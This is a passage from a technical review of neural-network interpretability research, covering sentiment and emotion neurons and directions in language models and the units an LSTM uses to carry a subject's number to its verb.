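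Radford and colleagues did not know why a single unit followed sentiment so closely. Their main guess was that sentiment helps with prediction. If a review has been hostile so far, "disappointed" is a more likely next word than "delighted". They saw the unit as a larger-scale version of the cells for quotation marks and line position that Karpathy and colleagues had found. They also suggested that the LSTM's gates may encourage the network to represent a property in a single cell. The first guess explains why the network would represent sentiment at all, and the second explains why one unit might do it, though neither rules out copies in other units.

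### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested directly whether other units held copies of the sentiment signal. They trained new classifiers on the network that Radford and colleagues had released, using all of its units, the sentiment neuron alone, or every unit except the sentiment neuron. Besides SST and IMDB, they used MR (short film reviews) and CR (Amazon customer reviews). The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent, as they reported it.

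| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Without the sentiment neuron, the classifiers lost at most 0.66 percentage points of accuracy, so the other units held nearly all the information the classifiers needed. The neuron also seems to capture less of the sentiment in short reviews than in IMDB reviews. On SST, MR and CR, it was about three points less accurate than the full set of units, which on SST means about 40% more errors.

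When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron, accuracy on SST rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in the test set. They take this as evidence that the neuron can make a classifier worse. They also deleted each of the other units in turn, and the most helpful deletion raised accuracy to 92.15%, even though that unit on its own was only slightly better than chance. Differences this small probably reflect random variation more than any harm done by a unit.

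They then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them for SST, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about 24 of the random sets should have included the sentiment neuron, so the result can't depend on it. Information about sentiment was spread widely through the network. This doesn't make the sentiment neuron ordinary, because a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak signals. Many of the individual units predicted sentiment poorly, although a few came close to the sentiment neuron.

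A sentiment unit also appeared in other training runs. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, one unit again stood out as a predictor of sentiment, but favourable reviews pushed it in the opposite direction. Nvidia had found the same reversal in its own copy. The sign is arbitrary, because the weights applied to the unit's output can reverse it.

All of these deletions changed only the list of numbers that the classifier received and left the LSTM intact. The sentiment neuron was still active while the LSTM read a review, and it could affect the gates of every other cell at the next step through the hidden state. Some of the sentiment information in the other 4,095 units may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest can claim that a classifier doesn't need the unit, but not that the LSTM can predict the next character or write a hostile review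 equally well without it.

Radford and colleagues intervened in the running LSTM, so they can claim that the unit affects the text the LSTM generates. But their experiment doesn't show that the unit is necessary. Testing that would require ablating the unit while the LSTM processes text, then measuring how much worse it predicts the next character and how much information about sentiment the other cells still carry.

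There was already reason to doubt that a unit's selectivity shows how important it is. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much damage its removal did. The correlation was 0.095 in one network and −0.428 in another. They did not test selectivity for features such as sentiment.

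Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, which lowered the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 units from 91.76% to 52.17%. With "Terrible" at the end of each CR review, accuracy fell from 91.38% to 48.01%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten positive words lowered it to 50.30%, about what the classifier would score by labelling every review positive.

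This classifier used only the cells' final values. When Donnelly and Roegiest gave a classifier each cell's average over the whole text instead, the extra words hardly affected it, and it scored 89.13% on SST with "Wonderful" added. But it was less accurate on ordinary short reviews, scoring 88.03% on SST. The test involved all the units, so it shows a weakness of the final state, not of the sentiment neuron in particular. The result still fits the description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, since the last value of such an estimate depends heavily on the last few words.

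### From one unit to one direction

In a transformer, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the hidden state to be meaningful. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction instead. A direction *d* is a list of weights, one for each coordinate, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying each coordinate of the hidden state *h* by its weight and adding the results gives one number, $h \cdot d$. A single coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

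To find the direction, Tigges and colleagues wrote short film reviews from a template, with slots for an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. They recorded the hidden state at the adjective and tried three methods. The first sorted the hidden states into two clusters without labels and took the line between their centres. The second trained a logistic regression classifier and used its weights as the direction. The third, distributed alignment search, looked for the direction with the greatest effect on the model's output. In Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the three methods gave very similar directions.

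The direction also tracked sentiment in text unlike the template. Tigges and colleagues measured its values in GPT-2 small on ordinary web pages and used GPT-4 to label the sentiment of the tokens. For tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% of values, the direction matched GPT-4's labels more than 90% of the time. Most tokens in between were neutral. The values also reflected negation. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" was negative in the first layers and positive a few layers later.

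### Swapping and removing the direction

To find out whether models use this direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped its value between a positive text and a negative one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (h_{\text{other}} \cdot d)\,d$$

If the value along *d* is 3 in the positive text and −2 in the negative one, the new hidden state has −2 along *d* and is otherwise unchanged. Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the model still assigned higher probability to positive words than to negative ones as the next token.

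Swapping the direction from distributed alignment search reversed Pythia-1.4b's preference in every case on the template reviews. Swapping the same direction on phrases from SST reversed it in 53.5% of cases. A random direction did so in 0% and 0.6% of cases, respectively. The SST result is good for a direction learned from a few template sentences, but it depends on the method. The direction from the two clusters reversed only 14.8% of the SST cases, and the one from logistic regression 16.8%. Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it chooses the direction by its effect on the output. Directions that look almost the same can evidently differ a lot in how much they change a model's behaviour.

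Removing the direction hurt performance more. Tigges and colleagues took sentences from SST that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they replaced the value along the direction with its average at every token and in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%. Doing the same to random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 2,000 full-length IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the direction reduced accuracy to 57%.

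Donnelly and Roegiest had not run this kind of test on the LSTM. After the intervention inside the running transformer, the model could no longer do most of the task. It had therefore relied heavily on a single number per token and layer, although computing that number takes a weighted sum over many hidden dimensions. The result does not show whether a newly trained classifier could still recover sentiment from what remained.

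### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also found that the models gathered sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment themselves, such as commas, full stops and names. When they removed the direction only at the commas in the SST sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it at every token. Replacing the entire hidden state at the commas with an average reduced accuracy to 81%, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that one direction.

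A second experiment used stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues swapped information between versions of a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending to other parts of the story. Swapping the information at phrases like "Jack loves parties" reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Swapping it at the commas and full stops had almost the same effect, a 37% reduction, and swapping everything reduced the preference by 75%.

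The full stops mattered more when more text separated a preference from the question. With no extra text, they had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases, and with 22 tokens of irrelevant text, they had 1.15 times the effect. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models with longer inputs may rely even more on summaries stored at tokens like these.

The LSTM's sentiment neuron also made large updates at the ends of phrases. Both kinds of network seem to summarize a clause once it is complete. As with quotation marks, the LSTM then has to carry the result forward in a cell, while the transformer can retrieve it through attention.

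### Neurons for separate emotions

Favourable and unfavourable are coarse categories, and researchers have since looked for neurons that respond to particular emotions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched the MLP neurons of two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used almost 294,000 short dialogues that another model had written, each expressing happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or surprise. For each neuron *u*, they measured how often it was active for each emotion *e*, turned these rates into shares $\hat{P}_{u,e}$ that add up to one, and computed the entropy:

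$$H_u = -\sum_{e} \hat{P}_{u,e} \log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

Entropy is highest when a neuron is equally active for all six emotions, and it is zero when the neuron is active for only one. Lee and colleagues used the term "emotion neurons" for the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the smaller model, anger had the most emotion neurons (1,882) and surprise had the fewest (1,070). These counts can't show that emotion neurons exist, because the method always selects 1% of a model's neurons, however weak their preferences are. To show that the neurons matter, researchers have to remove them and see what changes.

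Switching off emotion neurons had mixed effects. When Lee and colleagues switched off the disgust neurons in the smaller model, its accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%. Switching off the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy for happiness, and accuracy for anger rose slightly without the anger neurons. In the larger model, accuracy for disgust barely changed, while accuracy for surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%. Lee and colleagues think that, for some emotions, other neurons can take over when these are switched off. They also found that 48% of anger and disgust neurons in the smaller model overlapped, yet accuracy for disgust still fell sharply without the disgust neurons.

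Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used nearly the same selection method on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but tested it on a different set of dialogues. Setting the chosen neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3.47 points, whereas Lee and colleagues had seen it collapse, so the neurons chosen for disgust are not reliable detectors of it. Zheng and colleagues also found the neurons near the top of the model, while Lee and colleagues had found most of them in the middle layers.

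Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to a fault in the removal method and propose a new one. It picks the 10% of neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the emotion, and weakens them instead of switching them off. If accuracy on a set of practice examples does not fall, the method weakens them further. Accuracy then fell for every emotion, by 7.85 to 14.26 points, and fell by similar amounts on a second dataset.

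But the procedure keeps adjusting until it does damage, and it affects ten times as large a share of the neurons, so one would expect some drop even if these neurons had no special role. The drop would be evidence of a special role only if the same procedure did much less harm when applied to randomly chosen neurons.

Results from models that process speech are more consistent. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three such models in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. Deactivating the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion, and boosting them pushed the models' answers towards it. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for neurons chosen for their response to an emotion across several languages. The results may be more consistent because tone of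 voice gives these models a more direct cue than written dialogue does.

### Emotion units across languages

A unit that responds to sadness in one language might be responding only to that language's words for it. Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) tested this in *Lost in Activations* on text in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. They used XLM-R, a transformer trained on 100 languages, after training it further to classify emotions in English. Their "neurons" were the 768 dimensions of one vector, the second-to-last layer's hidden state for a special token at the start of each sentence. They called a unit polyglot if its average value for an emotion passed a threshold in all four languages, and monolingual if it did so in only one.

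About 15% of the units were polyglot and 35% were monolingual, while the rest responded only weakly. Arabic had 111 monolingual units and Japanese had 98, but Slovenian had only 13. Singh and colleagues think the model relies on shared units for Slovenian because the language resembles English more closely and because the model was trained on less of it. A few units stood out for sadness, while many responded moderately to joy.

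The model was not good at the task, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44 out of 1 in the four languages, so a unit that tracks what the model classifies as sadness may not track sadness itself very well. The share of polyglot units also depends on the threshold. Singh and colleagues found that the model's average activity for an emotion is similar across languages, with correlations from 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch to 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian. They did not ablate any units, though they name this as the next step, so their study doesn't show that the polyglot units carry what the model learned in English over to the other languages.

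### Writing with emotion

Most of this work concerns the recognition of emotions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a model expresses them, which is closer to the experiment in which Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron. They asked Llama 3.2, in a version with 3 billion parameters, to respond to everyday events in anger, sadness or another of the six emotions. From the hidden states they computed a direction $v_e$ for each emotion in each layer. They then scored every MLP neuron *j* by how far it pushes the hidden state in that direction:

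$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

Here $g_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is its list of output weights. The formula connects neurons with directions, and many neurons can contribute to one direction at once. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its output weights have a value of 0.3 along the direction, it contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A few neurons in each layer accounted for most of the emotion signal. When Wang and colleagues set the two to four highest-scoring neurons in each layer to zero, the hidden states moved sharply away from the emotion's direction. Removing up to 128 per layer made little further difference, and removing random neurons had almost no effect. However, they chose the neurons for pushing the hidden states along that direction and then measured movement along the same direction, so part of the drop follows from how they chose the neurons.

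The text a model writes is a better test. Wang and colleagues boosted selected MLP neurons and attention heads across all the layers, without giving the model any instruction about emotion. Its replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, according to another model whose judgements the researchers checked by hand. Asking for the emotion outright worked 98.96% of the time, and pushing the hidden states along the emotion directions worked 91.22% of the time. Boosting the selected components together is therefore enough to produce an emotional style. Radford and colleagues got that effect from one cell, but Wang and colleagues allotted about 560 components to each emotion.

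Other recent work has studied directions in a model's activations rather than single neurons. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words, using stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about each emotion. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

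The directions also affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The researchers stress that such effects don't imply that the model feels anything.

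The 171 directions differed most along an axis from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. This axis accounted for 26% of the variation among the directions, and it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Pleasantness is close to the property that the sentiment neuron followed in 2017. A second axis, which roughly separated calm emotions from intense ones, accounted for a further 15%.

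## How did an LSTM carry a subject's number to its verb?

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off each of an LSTM's 1,300 units in turn. They found two that were crucial for matching a verb to a distant subject in number (singular or plural), and then worked out much of what controls those two units. The researchers who studied the sentiment neuron never ran this kind of test on it.

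### The agreement test

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun before it, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor: it stands between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and sometimes leads people to choose the wrong verb form. To find the subject reliably, a reader has to know how the phrases of the sentence fit together, and any number of words can separate the subject from its verb.

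Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested neural networks on subject-verb agreement. They cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences just before a verb and trained a small LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but most of the sentences were easy, since a network that was given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. On hard sentences, with four attractors before the verb, the full network had an error rate of 17.6%, while networks given only nouns had error rates of up to 84%.

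A language model has no output for "singular" or "plural", so Linzen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. The model passed if it gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". A language model as small as the first network got 6.78% of sentences wrong and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A much larger model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of its two layers, got 28.5% wrong when there was a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to teach a network agreement.

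Linzen and colleagues also plotted the units of the network trained directly on verb number. One unit stored the number of the main subject. Another switched to the number of the new subject when the word "that" opened a relative clause, but lost that number if the clause was long. The plots covered a few constructed sentences, and the team presented them as a first look.

### Grammar or shortcuts?

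Two papers from 2018 contradicted the pessimistic conclusion about language models. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, using about 80 million words for each language and carefully tuned training settings. Their English model performed nearly as well on the sentences from 2016 as the network that had learned verb number directly. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues also found that LSTMs with enough capacity could learn agreement.

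A model might still score well by learning which words go together. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose the plural "bark" by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense versions. Italian speakers who took the same test dropped from 94.5% to 88.4%. Of the four languages tested, the LSTM scored lowest in English, at 81.0% and 74.1%, though the English test used only 41 original sentences.

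Nonsense words rule out shortcuts based on meaning, but not those based on word order. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found a word-order shortcut in LSTMs trained directly on verb number. They compared phrases such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers" with "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers". People made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause, as in the second phrase, but the networks made many more.

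The networks seemed to follow a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short. After "the lion that the tigers", the next verb belongs to the tigers and should be plural. When Linzen and Leonard added adjectives, as in "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers", the networks more often chose a singular verb, as if the clause were already over, even though "tigers" was still the last word before the verb. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, a test of several grammatical constructions published the same year (2018), also found a large gap between LSTMs and people.

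A network can get most answers right by using a good shortcut, so accuracy alone could not settle the dispute. Finding out how an accurate network produced its answers was more informative.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues studied the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had released. A unit here means an LSTM memory cell together with its entry in the hidden state. Units 1 to 650 are in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second. The test sentences followed fixed patterns, from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They set the units' activations to zero one at a time and ran the whole test for each.

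Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the network preferred the correct verb. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
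| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network did about as well as chance on the first sentence without unit 776. Removing unit 776 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit. They found no other unit whose removal consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance.

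These effects are much larger than those Donnelly and Roegiest saw when they removed the sentiment neuron from a classifier, and they come from the running network itself. On the natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues' test, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988 made little difference on those sentences, so a researcher who used only them would probably have missed that unit.

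When a name replaced the second noun, as in "the boys near Pat greet", the network was right only 68.9% of the time with all its units intact, and 39.9% of the time without unit 776.

### "The boys near the car greet", word by word

To carry "plural" from "boys" to "greet", unit 776 has to store a value when the network reads "boys", keep "car" from overwriting it, and output it when the network predicts the verb. An LSTM cell's gates can do all three. Lakretz and colleagues plotted the average gate and cell values for each word and found that both units worked this way. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, but they follow the pattern in those plots.

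| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate value | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.17 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.17 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.17 |

At "boys", the cell drops its old content and takes on the candidate value of −0.9. For this unit, a large negative value means the subject is plural. If the subject had been "boy", the input gate would have stayed low and the cell would have stored very little.

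At "near", the forget gate rises to 1 and the cell keeps its content. The input gate is still slightly open, so the cell also adds 0.3 × −0.9 = −0.27. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the number comes from the second noun, and a gate that shut immediately after "boy" would block it. The delay does little harm because an ordinary attractor rarely comes straight after the subject.

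The input gate has closed by the time the LSTM reads "car". The candidate value there is 0.9, which would have cancelled most of the stored −1.17, but the cell multiplies it by 0, so the stored value stays the same.

The network now has to predict the verb. The output gate opens and the unit's entry in the hidden state becomes tanh(−1.17), or about −0.82. The last layer multiplies this entry by a separate weight for each word and adds the result to that word's score. Unit 776 has negative weights for plural verbs and positive weights for singular ones. With weights of −1 for "greet" and 1 for "greets", the score of "greet" rises by 0.82 and that of "greets" falls by 0.82.

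Unit 988 is the counterpart for singular subjects. Its input gate opens for them, so it stores almost nothing at "boys". The gate also has to be closed at "car", a singular noun that could lead the unit to store "singular" and favour "greets". The two units also suppress each other. The weights between them are positive, but their values are negative while they hold a number, so an active unit pushes the other's input and forget gates towards 0.

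### The syntax unit

The input gates have to respond to a word's place in the sentence. If they closed at every "car", the network would fail to store the subject's number in "the car near the boys". Lakretz and colleagues guessed that other units tracked the sentence's structure and controlled the gates.

They measured structure by the depth of the syntactic tree, which is the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended at a given word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are", because the long subject is then complete. Depth tends to increase with a word's position in a sentence, so a unit that only counted words could appear to track depth. To prevent this, the researchers chose 4,033 words so that depth and position were not linked.

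They then trained a linear regression, a kind of probe, to predict depth from the hidden-state values of all the units. It explained 85% of the variation in depth on sentences it had not seen, and gave a few units unusually large weights. Removing these units together from the LSTM damaged agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size usually did. For "the boys near the car greet", the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.052).

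One unit in the group, number 1150, had a positive value from the subject until the main verb, then dropped sharply after it. This held when adverbs or a prepositional phrase came between the two. It also held across a relative clause with its own verb, so the unit does not just switch off at the next verb.

Unit 1150 can affect the number units because the hidden state from one word helps to set every gate at the next. For the forget gate of unit 776, the calculation is

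$$f_{776} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(v\,h_{1150} + r\big)$$

Here $h_{1150}$ is the value of unit 1150, *v* is the weight of its connection to this gate, and *r* is the total contribution of the current word, the other units and a constant. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If *r* is 0, the gate's value is 0.993 when $v\,h_{1150}$ is 5 and 0.007 when it is −5.

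The weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units, 776 and 988, had the right signs and were extremely large. With each connection scaled by how active its sending unit was, the one from 1150 to the forget gate was 8.1 standard deviations above the mean of all connections to that gate for 776, and 11.2 above for 988. For the input gates, it was 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below the mean. So while 1150 is positive, it holds the forget gates open and the input gates shut, and the number units keep the number they have stored. When 1150 turns negative after the verb, both effects reverse and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

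The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues inferred its role from its values and its connections. When they removed units one at a time, removing 1150 did not reduce accuracy to chance, so other inputs probably help control the gates. They could have tested their account by forcing 1150 to a negative value at "near" and checking whether unit 776 then took its number from "car", but they report no such experiment. They found no interpretable pattern in the other units in the group.

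### Ten units for the latest noun

Removing any one unit barely affected the network's performance on simple sentences like "the boys greet", which suggested that the network also stored number elsewhere. To test this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988 when the network processed the subject. They then applied it, without retraining, at each later word of sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

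They scored the classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if it ranks the sentences perfectly, 0.5 if it ranks them randomly and 0 if it ranks them exactly backwards. The score was fairly high up to the second "the", then dropped to about 0 at the second noun. This means that the units had switched to the new noun's number, in the same code that they had used for the subject's. If the information had faded instead, the score would have been 0.5. Classifiers that read only unit 776 or only unit 988 kept high scores throughout.

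Ten units in the second layer behaved like this. Their output weights separated singular verbs from plural ones, as those of the long-range units did. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did. So in "the boys greet", many units favour the plural verb at once, and removing any one of them does little harm. But in "the boys near the car greet", these ten units have switched to singular by the time the verb comes, and the network depends on unit 776.

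The LSTM therefore uses a very local code for number over long distances and a more distributed one over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that units 776 and 988 nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected that the short-range units sometimes outweighed these two, but left this for later work.

### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues state that their main findings held in English models with different random seeds and settings, but give no figures. A 2020 follow-up by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, has much more detail. It covers 20 Italian LSTMs, one from Gulordava and colleagues and 19 new ones that differed only in their seeds.

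In Italian, removing a single unit never brought accuracy down to chance. Removing unit 815, the most important one in Gulordava and colleagues' model, cut accuracy for a plural subject followed by a singular noun from 94% to 75%. The researchers then ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone, and removed them cumulatively in that order, starting with the most damaging. For plural subjects followed by singular nouns, average accuracy reached chance after two removals. No network needed more than three, so the circuit was still tiny, though its exact size varied.

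Networks also varied in how they stored number. Unit 815 handled both numbers, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular. Of the 20 networks, 19 had a top unit that held the subject's number across the attractor. Seven of these used one unit for both numbers, and the other 12 had a unit for one number only. Lakretz and colleagues found a similarly small circuit for gender in Italian, where adjectives agree in gender with the nouns they describe. "Il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" (the boy next to the mother is handsome) needs the masculine "bello", despite the feminine noun before it. With three units removed, accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. The team did not look for syntax units in Italian, so that part of the English account has not been replicated in detail.

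When they removed more of the top number units, accuracy for plural subjects fell to about 10%, far below chance, because the networks chose singular verbs almost every time. The singular attractor can't be the whole reason, because accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects followed by plural nouns. The Italian networks seem to default to singular and to use the long-range units mainly to override that default.

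Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the English LSTM. Their method splits every activation into the part that comes from a chosen phrase and the rest. The network's preference for plural verbs depended heavily on the subject, while its preference for singular verbs came largely from constants built into its gates. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing unit 988 hurt performance on sentences with singular subjects. Perhaps this singular default is too weak to outweigh a plural attractor without unit 988.

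### Two subjects at once

A circuit this small should have trouble tracking two subjects at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to carry the number of "boy" to "knows" while also carrying the number of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". If the long-range units are already storing the number of "boy", none are left to keep the number of "farmer" past "fathers". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would get the inner verb, "watches", wrong and the outer verb, "knows", right, even though the outer verb is much further from its subject.

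They made two further predictions that distinguished this explanation from a general difficulty with long sentences. If the inner verb directly follows its subject, as in "the boy that the farmer watches knows", the short-range units might carry its subject's number correctly. If one dependency ends before the next begins, as in "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the long-range units should have time to reset.

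In the Italian LSTM, the results matched the predictions. The network made almost no errors on sentences with one dependency after the other. The long-range unit's cell value returned to about zero after "says", and the unit then stored the number of "friend". In nested sentences, the unit held the outer subject's number until the outer verb, and the network usually got that verb right. When the two subjects differed in number and both dependencies were long, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually making it agree with the outer subject. When the inner dependency was short, it still made a fair number of errors but did better than chance.

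Researchers rarely study a network's internals, predict that it will fail on untested sentences, and then find that failure. The confirmed prediction is some of the best evidence that the circuit does what Lakretz and colleagues claimed in 2019.

### The same sentences, read by people

Lakretz and colleagues wondered whether people carry number in a similar way. Sixty-one Italian-speaking psychology students each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, and the researchers counted how often the students missed it.

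Like the network, the students found sentences easier when one dependency followed the other than when one was nested inside the other. In nested sentences, they made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and this difference increased errors more at the inner verb than at the outer one. If distance were the main source of difficulty, the outer verb should have been harder, so this result is a meaningful similarity between the students and the network.

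The network's accuracy fell sharply when the inner dependency was long, with a phrase like "near the fathers" between the inner subject and its verb. The students also made somewhat more errors, but the effect of mismatched subjects was not significantly larger than with a short inner dependency. Their accuracy stayed just above chance (*p* = 0.028).

The comparison is weakened by a difference in tasks. The network had to predict a verb it had not yet seen. The students saw the verb and judged it, after 40 practice sentences, and were told after every answer whether they were right. Their task may have been easier. The study is therefore good evidence that nested sentences are hard for both, but it is less certain how much better people are.

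### How syntactic is the circuit?

Lakretz and colleagues concluded that surface shortcuts could not fully explain agreement in the LSTM, and that the network had learned to use sentence structure to some extent. The ten short-range units do follow a shortcut, since they track the latest noun whatever its role, but units 776 and 988 do not.

The rule "store the first noun and use it for the verb" is a better candidate for those two, but the Italian networks count against it. It would pass all the tests that the researchers built from fixed patterns in 2019, because the subject was always the first noun in those sentences. In the Italian networks, however, the long-range unit drops the first noun after "the son says that" and stores a later one. A rule of holding the number until the next verb also fails, because in nested sentences the unit keeps the outer subject's number past the inner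 verb. The circuit is syntactic in the sense that what the unit stores, and for how long, depends on which verb belongs to which subject.

This circuit can carry the number of only one long-range subject, so it cannot apply the same steps to a clause inside another clause, as a general parsing procedure could. Lakretz and colleagues say that the network does not achieve genuine recursion. Too few examples of nesting are probably not the only cause. *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) describes networks trained on an artificial language full of deeply nested sentences. They handled longer dependencies than they had seen in training, but none systematically handled deeper nesting. A single unit in those networks could carry the number of several nouns, so a circuit's capacity depends on how it codes information as well as on how many units it has.

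The English circuit may also be less dependable than the 2019 results suggest, because that study's fixed-pattern agreement tests left out relative clauses. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested the same LSTM on sentences with a short clause inside a longer one. It got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time, even though units 776 and 988 should be good at carrying a number across a clause. When the inner dependency was long and the subjects differed in number, the LSTM fell below chance on the inner verb, as the Italian model had. Several transformers also did so in one of the two mismatched conditions.

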